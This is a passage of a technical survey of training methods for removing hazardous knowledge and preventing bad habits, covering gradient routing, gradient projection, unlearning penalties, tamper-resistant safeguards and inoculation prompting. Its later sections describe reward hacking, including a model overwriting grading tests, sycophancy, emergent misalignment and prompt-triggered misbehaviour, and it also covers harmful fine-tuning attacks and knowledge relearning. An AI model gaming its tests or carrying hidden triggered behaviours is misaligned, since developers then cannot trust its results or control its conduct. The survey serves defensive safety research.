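In their most realistic test, they trained a model with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text, plus 40 million each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. One GRAM model roughly matched five separately filtered models, in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost. They then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. At every size, GRAM stayed close to filtering on the core and forgotten data, and for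 both methods the forget compute ratio fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model improves on virology mainly by learning general English, which it also learns from the core data, while a large model gains more from virology itself.

The scaling result needs careful interpretation because there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM also did unexpectedly well on the subject it was supposed to keep, which the developers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients. More importantly, a compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in their summary for Anthropic's alignment blog that larger models are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to someone worried about misuse.

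With complete labels, routing wasn't necessary. Roland and colleagues got similar results by training a model on filtered data and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject, though GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once, because the adapters interfered with one another. GRAM also did much better when the researchers removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Its forget compute ratio was 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. For this experiment, the researchers had to shrink each module from 10% of the ordinary MLP's size to 1.25%, and let every unlabelled batch run through and update the whole network.

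### Moving knowledge that a model already holds

All these methods begin with an untrained network. If a developer already has a trained model, masking does little. In the two-parameter example, suppose pretraining has already brought *a* to 1. Forget data then produce no error, so *b* learns nothing. Deleting *b* therefore changes nothing, and the developer still has to remove the knowledge from *a*.

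Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* with a method called REX, published in October. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX first finds the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. It adds copies of eight of them to every layer and weakens the originals. Training then continues with attention and the other shared parameters frozen. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. General text updates the old experts and the router, and can't use the new experts. Two extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts.

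Deleting the new experts removes some of the hazardous knowledge but leaves much of it behind. On Intern-S2, one of three models tested, the original scored 83.4% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. After relocation, the full model scored 79.4%, and deleting the new experts lowered this to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of other experts, chosen at random, barely changed the score. With the gradient mask alone, without the extra loss terms or the block on general text, the score after deletion was 68.4%.

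To lower the score further, Jin and colleagues finish with RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on forget data. This took Intern-S2 to 29.6%. On another model, Qwen3.5, deletion lowered the score from 83.2% to 62.9%, and RMU then lowered it to 32.4%. Applied directly to the original Qwen3.5, without relocation, RMU alone lowered the score to 41.6%. Judged by these scores, most of the forgetting came from an ordinary unlearning method. The stronger argument for REX is that its forgetting withstood ordinary fine-tuning better than that of rival methods. Qwen3.5 also lost some related knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly because of biology and health questions.

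### What the mask does not prevent

A mask blocks only direct updates. The forget parameters still run in the forward pass on unlabelled data, so their output affects the error that every other parameter learns from. In the small model, *a* gained 0.125 instead of 0.5 because *b* was active. This influence produces absorption, but it also makes the rest of the network depend on neurons that the developer intends to delete.

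Gradients also travel backwards through the forget parameters into earlier layers. In a comment on Nardo's post, "the gears to ascension" predicted that this would teach those layers the same dangerous material, put the chance that a routed model would still learn it significantly at about 63%, and proposed a stop-gradient just behind the reserved weights. This concern applies most clearly to Expand-Route-Ablate, which leaves many layers unmasked. SGTM, published three months later, masks all the retain parameters on labelled forget data, so only unlabelled data can teach earlier layers in this way. Its low leakage suggests that the effect is small, at least in small models and for a subject as separable as Spanish.

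AdamW's running average of gradients can also undermine a mask. In these experiments the average keeps 90% of its value at each step, so a parameter still has about a third of its earlier momentum after ten masked steps. The labelled forget batch adds nothing to that momentum, but some earlier batches may have contained unlabelled forget data, and the parameter will keep moving in the direction they set. Roland and colleagues solve this problem by using separate optimisers, following Shilov and colleagues.

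Large training runs create another difficulty because they usually add up gradients from several small batches before taking a step. If one batch should update a module and the next should not, both gradients go into the same sum and can't be separated afterwards. Roland and colleagues found that this weakened their modules, because gradients from general text diluted the small signal from restricted text. They fixed it by running a module on detached copies of its parameters whenever it shouldn't learn from a batch. In a model with 200 million parameters, this raised GRAM's compute ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly affected forgetting. Details like this may be one reason they expect frontier developers to hesitate over the added complexity.

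### The dispute with data filtering

Nardo argues for routing on the grounds that labels will always be imperfect, and that a capable model will learn dangerous material from mislabelled documents whenever it helps to predict them. Routing gives the model an easier place to store that material. Nardo adds that this works only if the reserved part is large enough, since anything that doesn't fit will go elsewhere. The other two arguments are about control. First, with fifteen categories of dangerous knowledge, filtering would need 32,768 training runs to cover every combination, while one modular model might be enough. Second, a developer could partly disable a module to see how the model's behaviour depends on it, which isn't possible with a filtered model because it has no such module.

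The second argument is less decisive than it looks because adapters on a filtered model also avoid the separate training runs, although the adapters combined badly in Roland and colleagues' test. The third argument is still mostly a proposal. Imperfect labels are therefore the main reason to prefer routing.

The main objection is that dividing a network by subject makes training less efficient, because the network can reuse less of what it learns across subjects. Earlier modular designs lost a lot of efficiency this way. On short stories, DEMix reached a core compute ratio of only 0.25, because each expert had to learn basic language separately. GRAM avoids most of this loss with its large shared core and reached 0.94, close to the 0.96 of filtering. SGTM's 5% compute penalty is also modest compared with that of the original method. These results show that the penalty need not be prohibitive,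 but 5% of a frontier training run is still a lot of compute, and nobody has published a measurement of the penalty at that scale. Roland and colleagues describe GRAM as preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

Filtering can also discard harmless data. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, so using it would discard more than 8% of the training data. Routing helps here only if the developer leaves doubtful documents unlabelled. If a harmless article is labelled as dangerous, it will update only the forget parameters, and the developer will then delete what the model learned from it. In the Wikipedia experiments, leaving medicine and chemistry unlabelled helped the SGTM model keep more knowledge of both than the strictly filtered model did, while it ended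 up with less knowledge of biology than either filtered model.

Whether SGTM or filtering works better depends on the classifier that labels the data. Shilov and colleagues varied the rates of false positives and false negatives in their bilingual experiment. Unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did at most settings. Its disadvantage in English was largest when the classifier was good, so filtering is probably the better choice for a developer who trusts the labels.

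Nearly all of this evidence, however, comes from labels that researchers removed at random. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, and may miss documents in unusual formats, in other languages or on topics that their designers didn't think of. Absorption depends on similarity between the labelled and unlabelled documents. If the labelled documents are all about viruses and the missed ones are all about toxins, the reserved part may have learned little that helps with toxins, and the core will learn about them much as a filtered model would. The California and virology experiments suggest that the effect of narrow labels can extend to related material, but they don't show how far. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as an open question.

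## Gradient projection and penalty terms

Gradient routing controls which parameters an example can change, while gradient projection and penalty terms leave every parameter trainable and control the direction of the change. Gradient projection removes the part of an update that would damage something the developer wants to keep. A penalty term adds a second goal to the loss, such as doing badly on data the model is meant to forget. Projection protects a model only during the developer's own training, whereas some penalties are meant to produce weights that resist training by other people.

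### Removing a conflict between two gradients

When a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's data, a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by computing two gradients at every step. The user gradient *u* comes from the customer's data. The alignment gradient *a* comes from a small trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers, 100 by default.

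A training step along a gradient *g* with learning rate η changes the alignment loss by about −η(*a* · *g*), where *a* is the gradient of the alignment loss. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. When *u* · *a* is negative, where *u* is the customer's gradient, the customer's update raises the alignment loss, so the two gradients conflict.

SafeGrad then makes the smallest change to *u* that brings this product to zero. The shortest way to do that is to move along *a*, so the new gradient has the form *u* − *ca* for some number *c*. Requiring (*u* − *ca*) · *a* = 0 gives *c* = (*u* · *a*)/‖*a*‖², where ‖*a*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *a*. The projection rule is therefore

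*u*′ = *u* − [(*u* · *a*)/‖*a*‖²] *a*

If a model has two parameters, a user gradient of (3, −5) and an alignment gradient of (1, 1), the dot product of the gradients is 3 − 5 = −2 and ‖*a*‖² is 2, so *c* is −1 and the projected gradient is (3, −5) + (1, 1) = (4, −4). Its dot product with (1, 1) is zero. The original user step would have raised the alignment loss by about 2η, while the projected step leaves it about the same. SafeGrad then adds the alignment gradient, multiplied by a weight ρ, normally 1. The full update is (5, −3), which lowers the alignment loss by about 2η. If the gradients don't conflict, SafeGrad skips the projection.

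Projection adds some multiple of the alignment gradient, recalculated at every step. The multiple is 1 in the example and would be 10 if the user gradient were ten times as long. A developer who instead mixes safety examples into the customer's data fixes the balance in advance, so harmful data can outweigh the safety examples. Yi and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With mixing, the share of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 37.5% as the harmful part of the training data rose from 5% to 25%. With SafeGrad, it rose only from 3.3% to 4.2%, and accuracy on the customer's task stayed about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

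It is less clear how much of this comes from the projection. Even when the customer's data were entirely harmful, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients was only −0.16, so projecting would leave about 99% of the user gradient's length. The choice of alignment loss mattered a lot. SafeGrad uses KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, to compare the model's whole distribution over next tokens with that of the original model. With ten alignment examples, 4.6% of answers were harmful using this loss, compared with 31.5% when training on the refusals as ordinary text. The KL loss also needs a second copy of the model, and in one comparison SafeGrad used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

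### Why the protection is only local

The formula −η(*a* · *g*) is a first-order approximation that treats the alignment loss as linear, which is accurate only for small steps. If the loss in the example is *x* + *y* + ½(*x*² + *y*²) and both parameters start at 0, the alignment gradient there is (1, 1), as before. With a learning rate of 0.1, the projected step moves the parameters to (−0.4, 0.4). The linear terms cancel, but the quadratic terms raise the loss by 0.16. Halving the learning rate would cut the rise to 0.04, so small steps help, but a long run takes many of them.

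The rule also protects only the behavior that the alignment examples cover. If they all concern weapons, their gradient may contain little about fraud, and the projection will let through an update that makes the model more helpful to fraudsters.

### How Adam can undo a projection

Adam and AdamW keep a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divide the update by its square root. This gives every parameter steps of roughly similar size, but it also changes the direction of the update. If the divisors in the example are 4 and 2, the projected gradient (4, −4) becomes (1, −2). Its product with (1, 1) is −1, so the step raises the alignment loss by about η, even though the gradient was safe before the division. The full SafeGrad update (5, −3), which adds the alignment gradient, becomes (1.25, −1.5) and still raises the loss by about 0.25η. In this example, ρ would have to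 be more than 4/3 to prevent a rise.

The pseudo-code in *SafeGrad* applies the combined gradient directly to the weights, but the experiments used AdamW. Yi and colleagues confirmed that the conflict was zero after projection but before the optimiser acted, so their check couldn't detect any conflict that AdamW reintroduced. The low rates of harmful answers suggest that any such conflict did little damage in their tests.

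*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring the effect as the fraction of the update's length, after Adam's division, that lies in the directions the projection was supposed to remove. For (1, −2), this is about 32%. The simplest remedy is to project after the optimiser instead of before it. In the example, this turns (1, −2) into (1.5, −1.5), which is again neutral for the alignment loss. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) does this for agents that learn several games in turn, because passing projected gradients through Adam made them forget earlier games.

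Another problem is that Adam can cancel the protection when a developer only weakens the gradient in a protected direction. Suppose the developer halves one parameter's gradient at every step. Adam's running average of squared gradients falls to a quarter of what it would have been, and the square root of that average falls to half. Adam divides the gradient by this square root, so it takes the same step as it would have without the protection.

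Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, calculate that removing a fraction α of the gradient in one direction multiplies the effective learning rate there by about 1/(1 − α). For α = 0.5 this predicts a factor of 2, and they measured 2.14. They then trained a 256-million-parameter language model on eight subject areas in turn, with heavy overlap between new and old gradients. Standard projection methods scored 12.5 to 12.8 for forgetting, hardly better than the 13.2 for a model with no protection.

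The remedy from Hu and colleagues gives Adam the original gradient for its average of squares and the modified gradient for everything else. At a fixed strength, this made forgetting worse, with a score of 14.1. It helped only when they also weakened the protection automatically as the overlap grew, which lowered the score to 9.4. They treat their formula as a diagnostic approximation, since real Adam works on each parameter separately. Their experiments concern ordinary forgetting, not safety, but the operation on the gradient is the same. Developers cannot easily avoid the issue by choosing another optimiser. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists leading language models and finds that every one with a disclosed optimiser used a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, a newer method that also reshapes the update.

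### Protecting general skills from safety training

Safety training often makes a model worse at other things, an effect called the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces this effect, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). OGPSA computes the update from safety data and projects it to protect the model's general skills.

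OGPSA computes a reference gradient for each skill, for example one from data on helpfulness and one from data on truthfulness. It converts these into perpendicular directions of length one, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, by subtracting from each gradient whatever it shares with the earlier ones. It then removes all of these directions from the safety gradient *g*:

*g*′ = *g* − Σ (*g* · *d*ᵢ) *d*ᵢ

Stepping opposite to *g*′ is locally the fastest way to improve safety without changing the reference losses. Any permitted direction *v* is perpendicular to every *d*ᵢ, so *g* · *v* equals *g*′ · *v*. Among directions of length one, that product is most negative when *v* points opposite to *g*′. Unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA removes the shared component whatever its sign, so it also discards safety updates that would have improved a general skill.

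Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples and obtained these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Original model | Ordinary safety training | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Safety on requests from real chats (WildChat) | 16.0 | 64.2 | 57.6 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
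| Coping with adversarially altered text (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 |

OGPSA restored the factual score and most of the instruction-following, but lost a few points of safety. It did almost nothing for the last test, perhaps because neither reference gradient covered that skill. Sun and colleagues ran a related experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The SimpleQA score was 1.9% when they protected only helpfulness and 3.2% when they protected only truthfulness. The difference is small in absolute terms, but it follows the choice of reference data.

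The DPO experiment also shows that the local protection is quickly lost. The model scored 3.35% on SimpleQA when the reference gradients were refreshed every five steps. It scored 1.50% when the original gradients were used throughout, about the same as the 1.57% it scored without any projection. In the supervised experiment, refreshing the gradients increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took over four hours.

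### Keeping a layer's outputs fixed

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, protect the outputs of each layer instead of a loss, and this gives a stronger guarantee. Their method, GuardSpace, trains LoRA adapters, written here as a matrix product *BA*. Before training, they run harmful prompts through the model and record the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix *X*. They then build a projector *P* that turns every recorded input into zero and leaves perpendicular directions alone. During fine-tuning the layer uses *W*′ + *BAP*, where *W*′ is the frozen part, and since *PX* = 0,

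(*W*′ + *BAP*)*X* = *W*′*X*

On the recorded inputs, the layer gives the same output whatever values *A* and *B* take. This holds even with large steps or Adam's division, because the protection doesn't depend on the direction of any update. But *P* is part of the forward pass during training, so GuardSpace doesn't act only on gradients. After training, the developer can combine everything into one ordinary weight matrix.

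The guarantee covers only the recorded inputs, so it does not extend to a malicious prompt that produces quite different activations. The recorded inputs may also use every direction to some extent, because most layers of Llama-2-7B take 4,096 numbers as input and a few hundred prompts can easily contain more tokens than that. *P* could then keep no direction without affecting those inputs. A practical version would presumably have to treat slightly used directions as unused, which makes the protection approximate.

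Zhang and colleagues tested GuardSpace by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. After ordinary LoRA training, 56% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with 3.6% after GuardSpace and 2.4% for the original model. GuardSpace also did slightly better at the mathematics, at 28.0% against 23.8%. Besides using the projector, GuardSpace starts the adapters from the parts of the weights that matter least on harmful prompts. Removing this step raised the harmful share only to 5.2%, while removing the projector raised it to 52%. The harmful share was 24.8% with 120 recorded prompts and settled at 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

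All these methods work only if whoever runs the training applies them. Yi and colleagues assume that a provider fine-tunes the model and then hosts it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, design for the same provider, but their method uses a dot product of gradients to find and discard harmful training examples and does not alter the remaining updates. Because the projection rule does not make the finished weights harder to change, someone who has downloaded them can train with ordinary AdamW without the projection.

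### Penalties for unlearning

In reinforcement learning, a developer can add a penalty to the reward, but most unlearning methods add it to the loss. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares three common versions.

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on forget data with ordinary training on retain data:

*L* = −*L*(forget) + *L*(retain)

Both terms are cross-entropy losses. Since a loss has no upper limit, the first term never reaches a natural stopping point.

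Entropy maximisation has one. It trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary whenever it reads forget data:

*L* = KL(uniform, model's output on forget data) + *L*(retain)

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the activations *h* at chosen layers. On forget data it pushes them towards a fixed random direction *r*, and on retain data it keeps them close to the original model's activations *h*₀:

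*L* = ‖*h*(forget) − *cr*‖² + α‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *c* sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to preserve the rest.

Lee and colleagues tested these methods on a small model that knew English and Korean, with Korean as the forget data. After 100 steps, gradient difference had raised the Korean loss from 3.5 to 35.1, and entropy maximisation had raised it to 12.4. The English loss hardly changed with either method. Guessing uniformly over the model's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens gives a loss of about 12.5, so entropy maximisation had brought the model almost exactly to uniform guessing. Gradient difference had made the model confidently wrong, so the higher loss doesn't show that this method removed more knowledge of Korean.

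### The oracle-matching experiment

Each of these objectives is meant to approximate a model that was never trained on the forget data, which Lee and colleagues call an oracle. They asked what would happen if an unlearned model's outputs matched the oracle's perfectly. Since their models were small, they could train an oracle and use it as the target.

In the language experiment, the reference model had 100 million parameters and trained on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The oracle had the same design and trained only on the English. In a second experiment, with models of 300 million parameters, the reference model learned all four arithmetic operations along with some English text. Its oracle learned only addition and subtraction, with more English text in place of multiplication and division.

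Lee and colleagues then trained the reference model to imitate the oracle. They minimised the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions on both retain and forget data, so the reference model learned to respond to Korean just as the oracle did. For comparison, they trained a second student in the same way, starting from random weights. In both cases the divergence fell close to zero, so the three models' outputs were nearly the same.

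In the final stage, a relearning test, they fine-tuned all three models on forget data for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens in the language experiment and 2 million in the arithmetic one. They repeated this at ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, checked performance every five steps, and recorded the best result an attacker could have had at each point.

The former reference model quickly recovered Korean, multiplication and division. The oracle and the student that started from random weights learned much more slowly, at about the same pace as each other. The order was the same at every learning rate, so it doesn't depend on which one the attacker chooses.

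The second student makes this strong evidence. Both students had the same teacher, design and imitation data, and ended up with nearly the same outputs. They differed in their starting weights, so the faster relearning must come from something in the reference model that imitation did not remove. The match in outputs was close but inexact for both students, so the inexactness alone does not explain why one relearned faster. The larger uncertainty is whether the result holds at scale, because these models are tiny and Korean made up half of the reference model's training data, far more than any dangerous subject would in practice.

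The result also suggests a limit to what better unlearning objectives can achieve. Gradient difference and entropy maximisation train on outputs, with cruder targets than an oracle's predictions. If imitating the oracle perfectly doesn't remove a capability, a better output penalty probably won't either. The fresh student relearned slowly, which suggests a different remedy, unlearning first and then distilling the result into a new network.

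### Why knowledge can survive a penalty on outputs

Once the outputs are right, the loss stops falling and the gradient disappears, regardless of what the weights still contain. For example, suppose a model has two weights. The first, *w*, is in an early layer and computes something useful about Korean. The second, *r*, is in a later layer and passes the result on, so the output is *wr*. After pretraining, *w* is 4 and *r* is 0.5, so the output is 2. The penalty then trains the output towards zero, with loss ½(*wr*)².

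The derivative with respect to *w* is *wr*², which is 1, and the derivative with respect to *r* is *w*²*r*, which is 8, so *r* falls eight times as fast at first. If the steps are small, *w*² − *r*² stays constant because both squares shrink at the same rate. When *r* reaches zero, the early weight *w* is therefore √15.75, or about 3.97, which is less than 1% below its starting value. The output and both derivatives are then zero, so training stops changing the weights.

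Suppose someone fine-tunes the model to bring the output back to 2. The derivative with respect to *r* is about −7.9, so *r* recovers at once. In a model that had never learned Korean, both weights might be near 0.1, and the same derivative would be about −0.2, making the first step forty times smaller.

The penalty erases whichever weight starts out smaller, so if *w* had been smaller, it would have erased *w* and kept *r*. Both disappear only if they start out equal. Real networks have far more ways to suppress an output than this example does, and the oracle-matching experiment doesn't show which one the reference model used, but the same basic explanation fits that model's rapid relearning.

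RMU acts on internal activations, so it can't succeed by changing only the final layer. But the layers before the ones it targets can keep doing the same computation, and later training can reconnect them. In tests by Lee and colleagues, models relearned quickly after all three methods.

### Penalising what an attacker would achieve

If the danger is later fine-tuning, a developer can put that fine-tuning into the objective. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called tampering attack resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that already has some ordinary safeguard. At each step, TAR copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how dangerous the copy has become. It then updates the original model to make that attack less successful. The objective is

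minimise λ₁ · average of *L*ₜᵣ(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · *L*(retain)

where *L*ₜᵣ is low when the attacked copy is still safe, and the average runs over different simulated attacks. The retain term combines ordinary prediction loss with a penalty for moving the residual stream away from its values before this training.

Differentiating through 64 training steps would take a lot of compute. TAR avoids this by writing the attacked parameters as θ + δ and treating δ, the attacker's total change, as a constant. This works like the stop-gradient operation, so TAR computes a gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

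Tamirisa and colleagues first chose an *L*ₜᵣ that maximised the attacker's cross-entropy loss. The model learned to make that loss spike for the first few steps of an attack, after which it fell quickly and stayed low. Training for high entropy in the attacked model's predictions worked better and was eventually effective across all 64 steps.

TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 28.1%, close to guessing. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the score averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. But TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated academic subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

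Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, take another approach, in which harmful fine-tuning still works but ruins the model. Their method, SEAM, uses a gradient *m* from harmful examples and a gradient *b* from harmless ones, and its objective is

*L* = *L*(unlearn) + α*L*(refuse) + β cos(*m*, *b*)

The last term is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker's step along *m* then raises the loss on harmless tasks, for the same reason that the customer's update raised the alignment loss in the SafeGrad example. SEAM deliberately creates the kind of gradient conflict that SafeGrad removes. The unlearning term raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The refusal term trains the model to decline harmful prompts. Without it, the model's general performance collapsed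 before any attack.

Minimising the cosine requires second derivatives, which measure how each gradient changes as the parameters change. A complete set would have as many entries as the square of the number of parameters. SEAM estimates the required part by shifting the parameters slightly, recomputing the gradient, and dividing the change in the gradient by the size of the shift.

SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then attacked the model with harmful examples from categories absent from SEAM's training data. At the highest learning rate, the general score fell to 26.6% and the harmfulness score to zero, because the model no longer produced meaningful answers. The same attack left an undefended model with a general score of 48.9% and a harmfulness score of 77.5%. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks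 no longer damaged general ability, which confirms that this term causes the collapse.

An attacker can try to counteract the damage by also training on harmless examples. Wang and colleagues tested a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. The harmfulness score rose only to 9.5%, but general ability stayed at 50.8%, so the model didn't self-destruct and the other terms must have provided most of the protection. They leave open whether an attack designed to preserve the model's abilities would succeed. TAR and SEAM both depend on anticipating how an attacker will train, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found weaknesses in both.

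## Preventing bad habits during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers also want to keep models from picking up bad tendencies, such as flattering users or cheating on tests. Removing knowledge helps little here, because a model that can write a good software test can also write a useless one. They want the model to keep the skill without misusing it by default.

Bad habits often come from the same training data as useful skills. In reinforcement learning, a common cause is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. For example, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda built a coding task in which a model could overwrite the tests that graded its work. Training a model on a narrow bad habit can also make it behave badly in other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment.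 In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models trained only to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

### Supplying the trait from outside

Preventative steering, introduced in a 2025 paper on persona vectors by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, supplies the unwanted trait through a vector that is present only during fine-tuning.

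A model with a single weight shows why this can work. Suppose the training data show an amount *t* of the trait, the vector supplies α, and the weight supplies *w*. With the loss ½(*w* + α − *t*)², the gradient is *w* + α − *t*, so training stops at

*w* = *t* − α

If *t* is 1 and α is 0.8, the weight *w* learns only 0.2 of the trait, which is all that remains when the vector is removed. If the data show only 0.2 of the trait (*t* = 0.2), the same vector pushes *w* down to −0.6, so the finished model has less of the trait than its training data.

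In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) saw a similar overshoot when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary medical answers. The data did not encourage sycophancy or hallucination, but preventative steering lowered the scores for both from their normal levels to about zero. The MMLU score hardly changed.

Subtracting the vector after ordinary training would also give *t* − α in the one-weight model, but in a real model the timing matters. Chen and Arditi taught the same Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations. They expected this to encourage hallucination, because a model cannot tell a new fact from an invented one if it has seen neither. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also increased hallucination. They then made each kind of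 steering just strong enough to return hallucination to its original level. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with inference-time steering, which also damaged general knowledge. This may be because inference-time steering disturbs the activations on every prompt, including those the model would have answered correctly, while the preventatively steered model runs without a vector.

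### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting explicitly asks for the unwanted behavior in the training prompts. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on programming answers that all hard-coded the result of the one visible test. During training, they added instructions asking for code that would pass only that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than before training, presumably because it had also learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the same answers.

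Tan and colleagues used a training prompt to separate two harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

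The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows how this could happen. The gradient with respect to the model's score for the correct next token is *p* − 1, where *p* is the token's probability. If the prompt raises *p* from 0.05 to 0.9, the size of this gradient falls from 0.95 to 0.1, so training on that token changes the weights much less.

This suggests choosing a prompt by testing, before training, how strongly it brings out the behaviour. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues tested, prompts that brought it out more strongly tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The method failed in the fifth case because the base model didn't follow the instructions at all. Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

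Even a prompt that prevents a bad habit may not produce the behaviour the developer wants. A sycophantic mathematics tutor, for example, has to stop agreeing with wrong answers and start giving the right ones. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* retested the method on a version of the same mathematics task designed to rule out shortcuts, and found that the models rarely made genuine corrections.

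Both original papers used fixed training answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own, so the inoculation prompt may also make it hack more often during training. Even so, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in its production reinforcement learning. In a smaller experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that inoculated models learned to hack but were otherwise about as well aligned as models that never learned to hack. The same paper also describes a model first trained on synthetic documents that presented hacking as acceptable. The model came to express this belief, even in a debate, but still became misaligned when it learned to hack.

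*Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general prompts work well in reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on fixed answers has needed quite specific ones. This may be because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own hacks in response to the prompt, so they already have a high probability under that prompt. Hacks from another source may be improbable unless the prompt describes them.

### When the habit depends on the prompt

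A model trained with an inoculation prompt might simply learn to misbehave whenever it sees a similar prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can stop a learned trait from appearing once the prompt is removed. Rewording the prompt across training examples helped the wanted trait appear without the prompt, but also brought back some of the unwanted trait. However, inoculation does seem to have an effect of its own. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% and worked better than placebo prompts.

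Inoculation can leave a model with a strong habit that certain prompts trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format used for the 90 answers. Inoculated models almost never made this claim without a system prompt, but they made it nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. Some also made it when the system prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

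Training a model on its own answers reduces this problem but does not reliably solve it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they later gave it unrelated questions under the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Prompts that only resembled the training prompt no longer caused misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. In a related test, training on a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

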